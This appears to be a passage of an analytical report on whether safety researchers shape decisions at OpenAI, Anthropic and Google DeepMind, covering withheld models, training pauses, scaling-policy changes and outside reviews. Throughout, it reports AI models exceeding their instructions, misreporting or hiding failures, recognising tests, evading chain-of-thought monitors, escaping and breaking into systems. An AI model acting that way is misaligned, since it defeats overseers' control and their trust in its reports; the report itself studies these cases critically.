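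Suppose a programmer asks an agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, to repair one file and change nothing else. If the agent finds that the repair also requires changing a second file, it should stop and ask. If it changes the second file anyway, it exceeds its authority, and if it then reports that it changed only the first, it also misleads the programmer. The two faults are worse together, because a programmer who trusts the report won't look for the damage.

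The model's overreach was apparently a side effect of an improvement. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this ability against unauthorised behaviour. Jain also said that the model did not check back for further directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Customers pay for persistence when they give a model hours of work, so the researchers were objecting to something close to a selling point. That is harder than reporting a fault that the product managers also want to remove.

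Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". This wording puts the burden of proof on the model's builders, much as the US Navy does with its submarines. But Jain's comparison with GPT-6 Astra suggests that the bar was at least partly relative. To use invented figures, if GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped its authority in 6 of 100 test tasks, it would look unacceptable if the older GPT-6 Astra had done so in 4, but like progress if the older model had done so in 7.

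### Who objected and who decided

Beaumont writes that OpenAI's researchers voiced the concerns, but doesn't name them or their teams. They could have been Jain's testers, alignment researchers elsewhere in the company, or the people who trained the model. If the trainers themselves thought the model was not ready, there may have been no internal dispute. The case for the safety team's influence would be stronger if there were evidence that its testers objected and prevailed over product managers who wanted to keep the October date.

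Beaumont's report does not name a decision-maker either. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the final decision was probably Altman's or his delegate's, but the framework did not obviously require them to hold the model back. Its tracked capabilities do not include deception or overreach.

The framework had not prevented the previous model's release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* of GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in early September, describes it as the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level for cyber capability. The company released it with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, including those caused by misalignment rather than misuse. If GPT-6.1 Astra had similar hacking skills, its tendency to exceed its instructions might have undermined those protections, creating a problem under the framework. Otherwise, executives went further than their published rules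 required. That would be stronger evidence of the researchers' status, since they would have won the argument without a written threshold to cite.

Jain, rather than Altman or a product executive, explained the decision to the press. In July, Jain had been only the interim head of safety systems. OpenAI gave Jain some standing by letting its safety chief announce the cancellation, although it also had an obvious publicity reason to choose a safety specialist.

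Reporters disagreed about how final the decision was. Beaumont says OpenAI was delaying the model, while Ray says the company confirmed that it would not release it, after the Wall Street Journal reported that the launch had been scrapped. Four weeks later, OpenAI released a model with the same version number, GPT-6.1 Terra, which is covered in *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 26 October. The addendum includes tests of whether the model respects warnings and avoids deceiving users, which cover problems similar to those Jain described in GPT-6.1 Astra.

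Beaumont's account omits several facts that would show how much the researchers mattered. It gives no date for the tests and no scores, so the gap between the two models could have been large or small. It also leaves out what the Safety Advisory Group recommended and whether anyone argued for going ahead with the launch.

### The halt to training

OpenAI had stopped training its most advanced models a few days earlier. On Friday 25 September it disclosed that it was reviewing incidents involving its agents, and within hours it announced the halt, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again as new problems emerged.

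This was the second halt in three months, after the two-week pause in the summer. That pause was part of a slowdown that began before GPT-6 Astra came out. In early August, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical hacking skills in that model (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It expanded its testing and suspended internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

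| Date in 2026 | Step at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Expands testing of the coming Astra model |
| 18 August | Discloses the first pause in training |
| Early September | Releases GPT-6 Astra |
| 25–26 September | Halts training of its latest models |
| 28 September | Confirms that it will not release GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 26 October | Publishes safety results for GPT-6.1 Terra |
| 17 November | Publishes the safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra |

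The second halt had a condition but no end date, and OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met the condition. GPT-6.2 Astra came out less than eight weeks later. The halt may have been short, GPT-6.2 Astra may have finished most of its training before the halt began, or OpenAI may have exempted some kinds of training. Outsiders can't judge how much the company gave up without knowing which of these happened.

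A halt in those weeks may also have cost OpenAI less than usual. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that demand for GPT-6 Astra had strained OpenAI's compute so much that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Chips that are not training a new model can often serve paying customers instead. This does not make the halt insincere, but it weakens the argument that the halt must have been expensive for OpenAI.

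### What changed in GPT-6.2 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra was due sometime in October, so customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned for a successor to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the new Astra model as better at demanding work and cheaper to use because it produces less text along the way. Sol is a smaller companion model for everyday tasks.

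OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the models, has a section called "Blocker Deception". Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces the report's main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Both new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly tests of work as agents, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

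If these tests resemble the ones from September, OpenAI had brought the overreach back to roughly its old level but had not fully fixed the misleading reports. In *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, Owen (2026) relays a report that GPT-6.2 Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures in OpenAI's tests. A doubled rate is hard to interpret without the starting rate, since a rise from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100 would trouble a programmer much less than a rise from 20 in 100 to 40 in 100.

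In September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it reported its actions less honestly than its predecessor, yet in November the company released another model with a related weakness. There may be a good reason for the different decisions. Astra may have been much worse, or its dishonesty may have been unacceptable only in combination with its overreach. OpenAI also said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet to the new models. Or the researchers may have had less say in November, when the company had already missed one launch.

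The comparison with GPT-6 Astra is less reassuring for two other reasons. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, and a model that can tell a test from real work may behave better in the test. Mowshowitz argues that unchanged scores should therefore count as a decline. He also considered GPT-6 Astra badly aligned to begin with, so he sees matching it as a low standard.

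In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a second system reads the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had strengthened this monitoring after the summer's incidents, as one of its main new protections. Mowshowitz accepts that monitors with access to both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage, at least for now.

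Altman said at the launch that OpenAI had more work to do on making the models "nice to work with". Mowshowitz (2026) is more critical. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, he describes a model that solves very hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted, and so commonly goes beyond its task. He is one commentator summarising mixed feedback, and his impression cannot show whether the fault has become more common. But Jain gave the same kind of fault as a reason for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra.

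### Why OpenAI held the model back

OpenAI argued that its July reorganisation would let safety staff shape launches earlier by placing them inside research. The September decision gives this some support, since researchers' concerns evidently reached someone who could act on them. The timing is less favourable, because the company dropped the model only days or weeks before its launch, when a team involved from the start might have corrected the behaviour during training. However, the reorganisation was probably too recent to have affected much of that training. Records of when safety staff first saw the problem, and what they asked the trainers to change, would show whether their new position helped.

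The summer's incidents are a more obvious cause. OpenAI's agents had repeatedly acted outside their instructions, affecting another company and several government websites. In the spring, a researcher who warned that a model might exceed its authority was making a forecast, and a product manager could reasonably ask for proof. By September, such a researcher could point to actual incidents, and Hickson and colleagues' theory would predict that her influence grew.

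Influence of this kind is probably strongest for warnings that resemble the last accident, and GPT-6.1 Astra's overreach closely resembled the summer's incidents. Executives might have been no more attentive than before to a researcher worried about biological weapons. The influence may also fade unless someone turns the lesson into a rule, as the Navy did after it lost the submarine Thresher. OpenAI could set a fixed limit on overreach and false reporting for every model, and bar the people responsible for a launch from granting exceptions.

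Incidents alone cannot explain why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, because the company released GPT-6 Astra after the most serious of them had become public. The test results are the most likely reason it treated the two models differently. However, the later disclosure about government websites came just before the cancellation and may have made executives more cautious than they had been three weeks earlier.

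Governments were also paying attention to AI companies. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation the day before its president, Greg Brockman, was due at a White House meeting of AI executives with President Trump. Altman was due to address the company's developer conference the same day. According to a news report republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, a bill in Congress would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut their models down, and the European Union had gained powers in August to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine their makers.

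The White House is unlikely to have pressed OpenAI to hold back a model. Condon quotes Trump as saying the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and reports that he thought fears about AI were overblown. Congress, the European Union and public opinion are more plausible sources of pressure. Transluce, an outside evaluator, was publishing its own findings about agents that appeared to be OpenAI's, so the company could not control what the public would learn. But if the law were the main cause, other companies selling in Europe should have behaved similarly, and in August they did not. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its work days after Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough to carry on.

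Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public. This could have pushed OpenAI toward releasing the model, because investors want growth, or toward cancelling it, because they dislike lawsuits and a model that deceived its users might cause a scandal while the company was raising money. Anthropic had the same incentive and chose differently in August, so the planned offering cannot explain the difference between the companies, though it could still have affected OpenAI's September decision. Internal messages showing that lawyers or bankers raised the model's faults before the researchers did would be strong evidence that it had.

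Altman may already have agreed with the researchers and needed little persuading. Siddiqui, citing Bloomberg, reports that Altman told an all-staff meeting in early September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. He had also warned publicly that companies lacked adequate safeguards for their most capable systems. But *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes a shift of resources towards safety in August, after an unreleased model escaped, so Altman's views may have been a response to the incidents. His statements before July about dangerous behaviour in models would help show whether he already held these views.

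OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. The company was short of compute, and GPT-6.2 Astra did the same work with less. If GPT-6.2 Astra was already nearly ready in September, OpenAI lost little by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra and might have wanted to do so anyway. The company's development schedule would settle this. If a plan from August had GPT-6.2 Astra arriving in November, a month after GPT-6.1 Astra, that would suggest OpenAI had intended to sell both and gave one up.

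Two of these causes probably combined. The incidents made executives willing to cancel a launch, and the tests revealed that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than the model already on sale, which nobody would otherwise have known. On this reading, the safety staff had real influence, but it depended on a recent scare and on executives who were ready to listen. The safety staff still had no power to block a release, and one decision two months after the reorganisation cannot show that safety work had become a route to the posts that have that power.

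### Three dismissals

On 1 October, three days after confirming the cancellation, OpenAI fired three employees. Curi reported that the company fired them for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The timing alone does not show that the dismissals were connected to GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI's allegation does not establish what the employees did.

An AI company has legitimate reasons to protect information, since a leaked description of how a model evades its safeguards could help attackers, and leaked training methods could help a competitor. But the confidentiality rules that protect this information also cover most of what safety staff know. A tester who thinks executives are ignoring a dangerous result can hardly explain the problem to a regulator or a journalist without describing the result. Google's dismissal of Margaret Mitchell raised the same difficulty.

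Whether OpenAI's dismissals punished carelessness or dissent depends on what the information was, who received it, and whether the company treats other leaks the same way. If the company fires an employee for giving a reporter a worrying test result but keeps one who leaked flattering news about a coming product, colleagues will conclude that it fired the first because the news was bad.

Even a fair dismissal can make other people cautious. Safety researchers at OpenAI cannot stop a release, so the possibility that a problem will become public is one of their few sources of leverage with executives. If they had a clear, protected way to report problems to the board or a government office, the company could enforce confidentiality without removing that leverage.

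### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, a former safety lead at OpenAI, resigned over safety concerns and set out his criticisms in an essay for The Atlantic. He said that the "culture is broken" at the company in a radio interview broadcast on 10 October, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026).

OpenAI took nearly the opposite position in the weeks around Robinson's departure. Jain had said on 28 September that "we have an extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment", and the company could cite the cancelled launch and the halt to training as evidence. Jain was talking about GPT-6.1 Astra and did not address Robinson's criticism.

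The two views can both be true. Robinson was describing a culture, which covers hundreds of small decisions about how long to test, whose objections are heard and who is promoted, while Jain was describing one model that missed one standard. If executives heeded one warning in ten, to take an invented figure, they would still occasionally cancel a launch, and a safety lead who had seen them ignore the other nine might well call the culture broken.

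His criticism also affects how to interpret the September decision. In a company where safety objections routinely change products, staff catch most problems early, so cancelled launches should be rare. A last-minute cancellation can mean that the final check worked, but it can also mean that earlier objections failed to change the product. OpenAI could show which by publishing, for each major model, how many safety objections its staff raised before the launch review and what happened to them.

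## Anthropic, a company founded by people from safety research

The OpenAI researchers who worried about GPT-6.1 Astra had to persuade someone above them. Anthropic's researchers work for people who already share many of their worries, because former OpenAI staff with a strong interest in safety founded the company in 2021 and still run it. If careers and internal status explain why safety objections so often fail at other companies, Anthropic should make different decisions from its rivals when safety costs money.

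### Who holds the deciding posts

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he began working on the dangers of AI in 2016. His sister Daniela, the company's president, ran safety and policy at OpenAI. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had lost out to products, and joined Anthropic that month to continue his alignment research.

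Several of the founders are at least as well known for making models more capable. Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI when it built GPT-3. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish helped write a 2020 paper showing that language models improve predictably as developers add data and compute, which encouraged companies to build much bigger models. The founders therefore had the respect of model builders, which a sponsor needs under Rosen's theory. But nobody promoted them into their posts, so while Anthropic can show whether leaders with a safety background make different decisions, it is a poor test of whether a junior safety researcher can become one.

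Kaplan and McCandlish have also both held the company's most powerful safety post. In October 2024, Anthropic announced that Kaplan, its chief science officer, would succeed McCandlish, its chief technology officer, as Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the version of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force in spring 2025, the officer had to approve relevant training and release decisions on the basis of test results. The officer also checked major contracts against the policy and received reports of breaches, which employees could submit anonymously.

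On paper this is blocking power, which OpenAI's framework gives to none of its safety staff. However, a chief science officer is also responsible for producing better models, so he has to approve work he helps direct. One official in Houston was in a similar position before NASA lost the shuttle Columbia. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell whether the officer has ever used the power, because a founder's refusal would look like ordinary company policy.

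Anthropic's other unusual arrangement is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members are supposed to have no financial stake in the company. *The Filing* (thesythesis.ai) describes up to five independent trustees with a growing right to choose the company's directors. The trustees can also ask for an outside review of the company's risk reports, but *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz) found that they had not done so by August 2026.

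The trustees do not approve models, so their influence depends on whom they choose for the board. Two of their early choices, Jay Kreps of the software company Confluent and Reed Hastings of Netflix, came from business. Ben Bernanke, one of the newer trustees, is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. People with these backgrounds may be very good at resisting investors, but they would probably rely on Anthropic's staff to tell them whether a model was dangerous.

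Outsiders know less about budgets and staff. Olson counted about 373 safety staff at four companies. Subtracting the reported 200 or so at OpenAI and two or three at xAI leaves roughly 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. Anthropic's securities filing of 2 November 2026 disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. The company will probably owe most of that money whether or not it has a new model to sell, which suggests that delaying a release has become expensive. The total does not show how much compute safety researchers receive.

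### Stronger safeguards and a restricted model

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's policy originally defined levels of capability and the safeguards each one required, which the company called AI Safety Levels. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under level 3. The safeguards included tighter security against theft of the model and filters against requests for help with biological and other weapons of mass destruction.

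Anthropic said at the time that it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 needed these protections, though it had not established that they were necessary. Anyone inside the company who wanted weaker safeguards therefore had to prove that the model was safe, as the US Navy requires when it certifies submarines. The filters cost money to run and sometimes block legitimate biologists. But eight days before the release, the people at Anthropic who applied the standard had made it easier to meet by revising the policy so that level 3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders.

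The company gave up more in April 2026, when it decided not to sell Claude Mythos Preview to the general public because of the model's hacking ability. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* reports that Anthropic instead used the model with partners to find and fix security flaws. In June, the research group Epoch AI found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was less clear. Anthropic waited until that month to sell a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The US government then forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

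The Mythos decision also has less flattering explanations. Mythos may have been expensive to run when compute was scarce, and withholding a model as too dangerous to sell is good publicity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubts that the company's costly safety decisions were schemes of this kind, but suspects that other legitimate considerations left it little choice in several of them. Even so, the timing favours the safety explanation, because Anthropic restricted Mythos before any of its models had caused a public accident.

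In October 2026 Amodei gave his own list, reproduced by Mowshowitz, of decisions that he said had helped safety and cost the company money. He included the delay to Mythos, the biological safeguards, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and support for SB 53, a California AI safety law that he says was politically dangerous to support. He also cited a dispute with the Pentagon. According to Tom's Hardware, the Trump administration wanted Anthropic to remove guardrails, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk when it refused.

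These decisions were costly, but only some of them suggest that a safety team influenced the company. A chief executive can refuse to sell to China or quarrel with the Pentagon without consulting the people who test the models. The biological safeguards are better evidence, because Amodei says they followed worrying results in trials that staff ran to measure how much the models helped people with dangerous biology.

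### The end of the promise to pause

The first version of the policy, in September 2023, committed Anthropic to pause development and release if its models reached the next level before adequate safeguards were ready. GovAI counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. By spring 2025, Anthropic had already softened its commitment. If a model needed level 3 safeguards that were not ready, the company would first "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels".

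Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the company replaced the commitment with regular risk reports, outside expert review in certain cases, and a list of goals it described as nonbinding. It also recast some safeguards as recommendations to the whole industry. The same month, the company raised $30 billion from investors.

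Kaplan, whom Anthropic had put in charge of enforcing the promise, explained to Time why the company had withdrawn it. He said it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead", because if a careful developer stops while others continue, less careful ones will build the most advanced models. This is a serious argument, but it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise despite already having competitors. The difference in 2026 was that the models were by then much closer to the abilities that would have triggered a pause.

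Time reported that under the new version, Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. But the company's own leaders have to judge whether both conditions hold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, also keeps an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

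Nonbinding goals can still direct work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes one such goal, set in February, to build an internal method for breaking the company's own weapons filters. The method had to be at least as effective as the hundreds of outsiders Anthropic pays to try. Anthropic met the goal in October, almost three months early. However, it had expressed moderate confidence in the goal from the start, and meeting it did not require the company to hold anything back.

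Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, listed the dropped commitment among nine decisions that he thought contradicted Anthropic's reputation. The list also included deals for $500 billion of compute, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, the fact that Claude now "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI development tasks, and a company comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Calvin also objected to a separate compliance document that, in his view, contained nothing binding on how Anthropic uses models internally.

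Amodei answered that the compute deals and research spending were ordinary business and that the policy changes gave the company flexibility it needed. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled some other matters better, including a letter to Congress that blamed hacking by Claude models on a badly configured test. His main defence was a strategy he calls the "race to the top", in which a company raises the standard for everyone by showing that it can build AI responsibly. He thinks this works far better for a company at the frontier.

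### The summer incidents and the November threshold

The hacking that Calvin mentioned tested the idea that safety-minded leaders act before others do. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. The UK's AI Security Institute reported another a few days later. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models, including a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

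By then OpenAI, which did not have safety researchers at the top, had already disclosed its first pause in training, at a time when Anthropic was insisting that its own measures were good enough to continue. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both companies had reported slowing their reinforcement learning for safety by late September. OpenAI's incident was arguably more serious, because its models had attacked another business, but Anthropic's leaders do not seem to have needed less evidence than OpenAI's to slow down on this occasion.

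In an amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met a threshold in its own policy for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. Such AI worries safety researchers because each model could help build a stronger one faster than people can check it. The company based its statement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, and said it had not observed current models speeding up research enough to meet the threshold.

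Anthropic did not stop. It had released its strongest public model, Claude Fable 5.2, the day before the filing, and it sold shares to the public on 19 November. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the sale raised a record $81 billion. Even the 2023 policy might not have required a pause, because meeting the threshold does not prove that the company's safeguards were inadequate. But it would have required the company to show that the safeguards were ready before continuing.

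On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. He said that no particular incident had caused the delay and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. Ortutay quotes him calling a general pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible.

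This delay is harder to explain away than most because it came eleven days after the share sale, when new investors were watching for growth, and it followed no accident. It also fits the law Amodei was proposing, which would block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. But the company could choose when the delay began, and investors had already paid by then. Internal records of when safety staff first asked for more time would show whether the sale affected the date.

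### METR's reviews

Most of what outsiders know about Anthropic's safety work comes from the company. The main exception is a set of reviews by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

| METR's review (2026) | What METR could see | Where it agreed with Anthropic | Main criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, on models automating research | The company's February risk report and some private material | Risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low | Weak evidence, including a flawed staff survey |
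| October, on misaligned models | The company's internal August risk report only | Risk as of July was low | Evidence far from adequate to rule out misalignment |
| November, on models automating research | A private version of the August report and extensive internal data | Risk from the models of 15 July was low | Those models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold |

In its May review, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on the company's evidence alone. METR agreed with the conclusion because its own tests of the model supported it and nobody had reported the model automating a key field of research. Anthropic had relied partly on asking a few employees how they used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

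In the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards or alignment training, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that the company withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

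This finding is awkward for a company whose leaders come from safety research. If the risk is low because the models have limited ability, that reassurance will weaken with each stronger model Anthropic builds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a long section on the limits of its own case. Mowshowitz's summary lists several lapses the report disclosed, including one in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. Safety staff evidently had enough standing to get embarrassing facts into a public document, but they had not prevented the lapses.

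METR's access improved that autumn. In September Amodei promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", comparing them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The Japanese journalist Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reports that on 15 October Anthropic announced such access for six METR staff, giving them company hardware and a workspace and keeping no veto over their risk analysis. METR had started its October review under older terms, which allowed Anthropic to veto publication, but the company removed nothing.

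The fuller access came with heavier redaction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, and it would be a good safety reason for secrecy too, but the redaction leaves other scientists unable to check the most important claim.

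METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on the same day, 5 November. METR concluded that the August report had understated the acceleration and that the mid-July models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. This is the best sign in the record that outside evaluators changed one of the company's official judgements. But METR's staff had been working with Anthropic's staff for weeks, and the company may have been reaching the same view on its own. Anthropic also based its statement on expected progress, so it did not concede that METR was right about July.

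Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR cannot restrain the company because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants, and some of METR's people have, by METR's own account, strong social ties to employees of AI companies. An accountant with such ties to a client would have to decline the audit. The reviews partly answer this objection by showing that METR is willing to criticise Anthropic in public. They do not answer the point about authority, since METR can publish a warning but cannot delay a model's release.

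Cotra, who works at METR, worries instead that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify. She thinks evaluators should concentrate on publishing evidence so that other scientists can judge for themselves. By her standard, the redactions in November were a bigger loss than METR's lack of a veto.

### Resignations and dissent

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026, about two weeks before the company dropped its commitment to pause. In a public letter, he warned that the world was in peril from several connected crises, including AI. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and in the company, how hard it was to let values govern actions under pressure. The letter suggests that a senior safety researcher at Anthropic felt the same pressures as people elsewhere, but it is weak evidence about any particular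 release because he did not name a decision he opposed.

Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September drew much more attention. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes him as a 27-year-old researcher in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He did not work on safety. Coxon wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself. He believed researchers saw the dangers but carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped.

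Coxon, who had been at Anthropic for only four months, told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead. He worried that it might do so later, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". He also thought the company sometimes justified its pace with excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He thought the company was making an honest effort but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligent AI, and was not clearly on course to find one. paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) reports that Amodei wrote that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that the company had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed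 when the two are in tension".

A head of alignment who can say this in public and keep his job has a status that Google's ethics researchers lacked in 2020. What that status gets him is less clear. If the chief executive already accepts the warning, repeating it cannot change his mind, and they are left to debate what the company should give up because of it. Miles Brundage was in a similar position at OpenAI, where he thought the leaders would not dispute his view that they were unready.

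Many other employees apparently share these fears. Axios reported on 24 November that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Six days later it announced the six-week delay. The employees may have influenced that decision, or executives may have already decided to act on the same concern.

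Outside critics went further. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the dropped commitment to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Some signers want AI development to go faster and others want it to stop, so they probably signed for different reasons.

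Much of the dispute between Anthropic and its critics is about what standard to judge the company by. Amodei compares its record with what its rivals do and with how much it has sacrificed. The signers ask whether the result is safe, and Hubinger's remarks suggest that some of Anthropic's own safety leaders would hesitate to say yes. Mowshowitz thinks a company can be the best available option and still fall short of what the situation requires.

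### Whether safety leaders steer or competition steers them

In his November essay, Amodei separates the question of whether to build AI from how to build it, and argues that the people who build it can change the size of the risk. Anthropic's record largely fits this distinction. Its leaders have changed how the company builds AI by adding safeguards, restricting a model and delaying training. But they have never let a safety concern stop the company from competing to build the strongest model, and they withdrew a promise that might have required it to stop.

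Within those limits, the founders' backgrounds seem to matter. The founders activated level 3 safeguards, restricted Mythos and announced the November delay without waiting for an accident, while OpenAI made its largest sacrifices after its models had attacked another company. People who have spent years imagining how a model could go wrong may need less proof before they act, although Anthropic's slower response in August does not fit this pattern.

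The companies differ much less in how much they gave up. Anthropic's customers waited about two months for a Mythos-class model, and the November delay is due to last at least six weeks. OpenAI, with fewer safety researchers at the top, stopped training twice in 2026 and left its customers without a replacement for GPT-6.1 Astra for up to seven weeks. If competition determines how long a leading company thinks it can wait, the limit appears to be similar for both.

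Safety leaders could end up in this position without becoming cynical. Promotion or shares worth billions of dollars may change what people want, but Amodei's strategy would lead him to the same position even if his motives never changed. He believes that only a company at the frontier can raise the industry's standards, so he would see falling behind as a loss for safety. The spread of safety frameworks to 11 other companies gives that belief some support. The belief also means that he would usually make the same choices as an executive who simply wanted to win, and outsiders could rarely tell them apart.

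The two would differ only if safety required Anthropic to give up its place among the leading AI companies for a long time. Amodei says the company would stop if it concluded that it could not build AI safely, but he has not said what evidence would convince him. The 2023 policy was more useful because it named the conditions for a pause in advance, so a tester with a bad result could point to a written promise. Now a tester has to persuade the founders that the result is bad enough to justify losing ground to OpenAI.

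## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Unlike those at Anthropic, safety staff at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI answer to people who also run large businesses outside AI: Sundar Pichai at Google, Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, and Elon Musk, whose rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. Google DeepMind researchers have described in some detail how they win arguments there. Outsiders know about Meta and xAI mostly from leaked documents and former employees, who may be more inclined to describe failures.

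### Who approves a Gemini release

Google DeepMind builds Google's Gemini models. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and a colleague founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind* lists safety teams that study what happens inside a model, test it for dangerous abilities, and work on keeping control of it if it is misaligned. In 2025 Legg was the executive sponsor of the main technical safety group, so it had the kind of respected senior backer that Rosen's theory requires.

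| Body | Who sits on it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| AGI Safety Council | Legg leads it | Recommends safety measures |
| Responsibility and Safety Council | DeepMind's chief operating officer is a co-chair | Reviews work internally |
| Launch Review forum | Members not named | Approves model releases |
| AGI Futures Council | Google's senior managers and directors of its parent, Alphabet | Advises managers and the board on long-term risks and benefits |

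Google DeepMind (2025) described the first two bodies in April 2025, and Google's *Progress Report* (2026) described the others in February 2026. Only the Launch Review forum approves models. Without a list of its members, outsiders cannot tell whether any safety researcher has a vote there, or whether one objection can stop a release.

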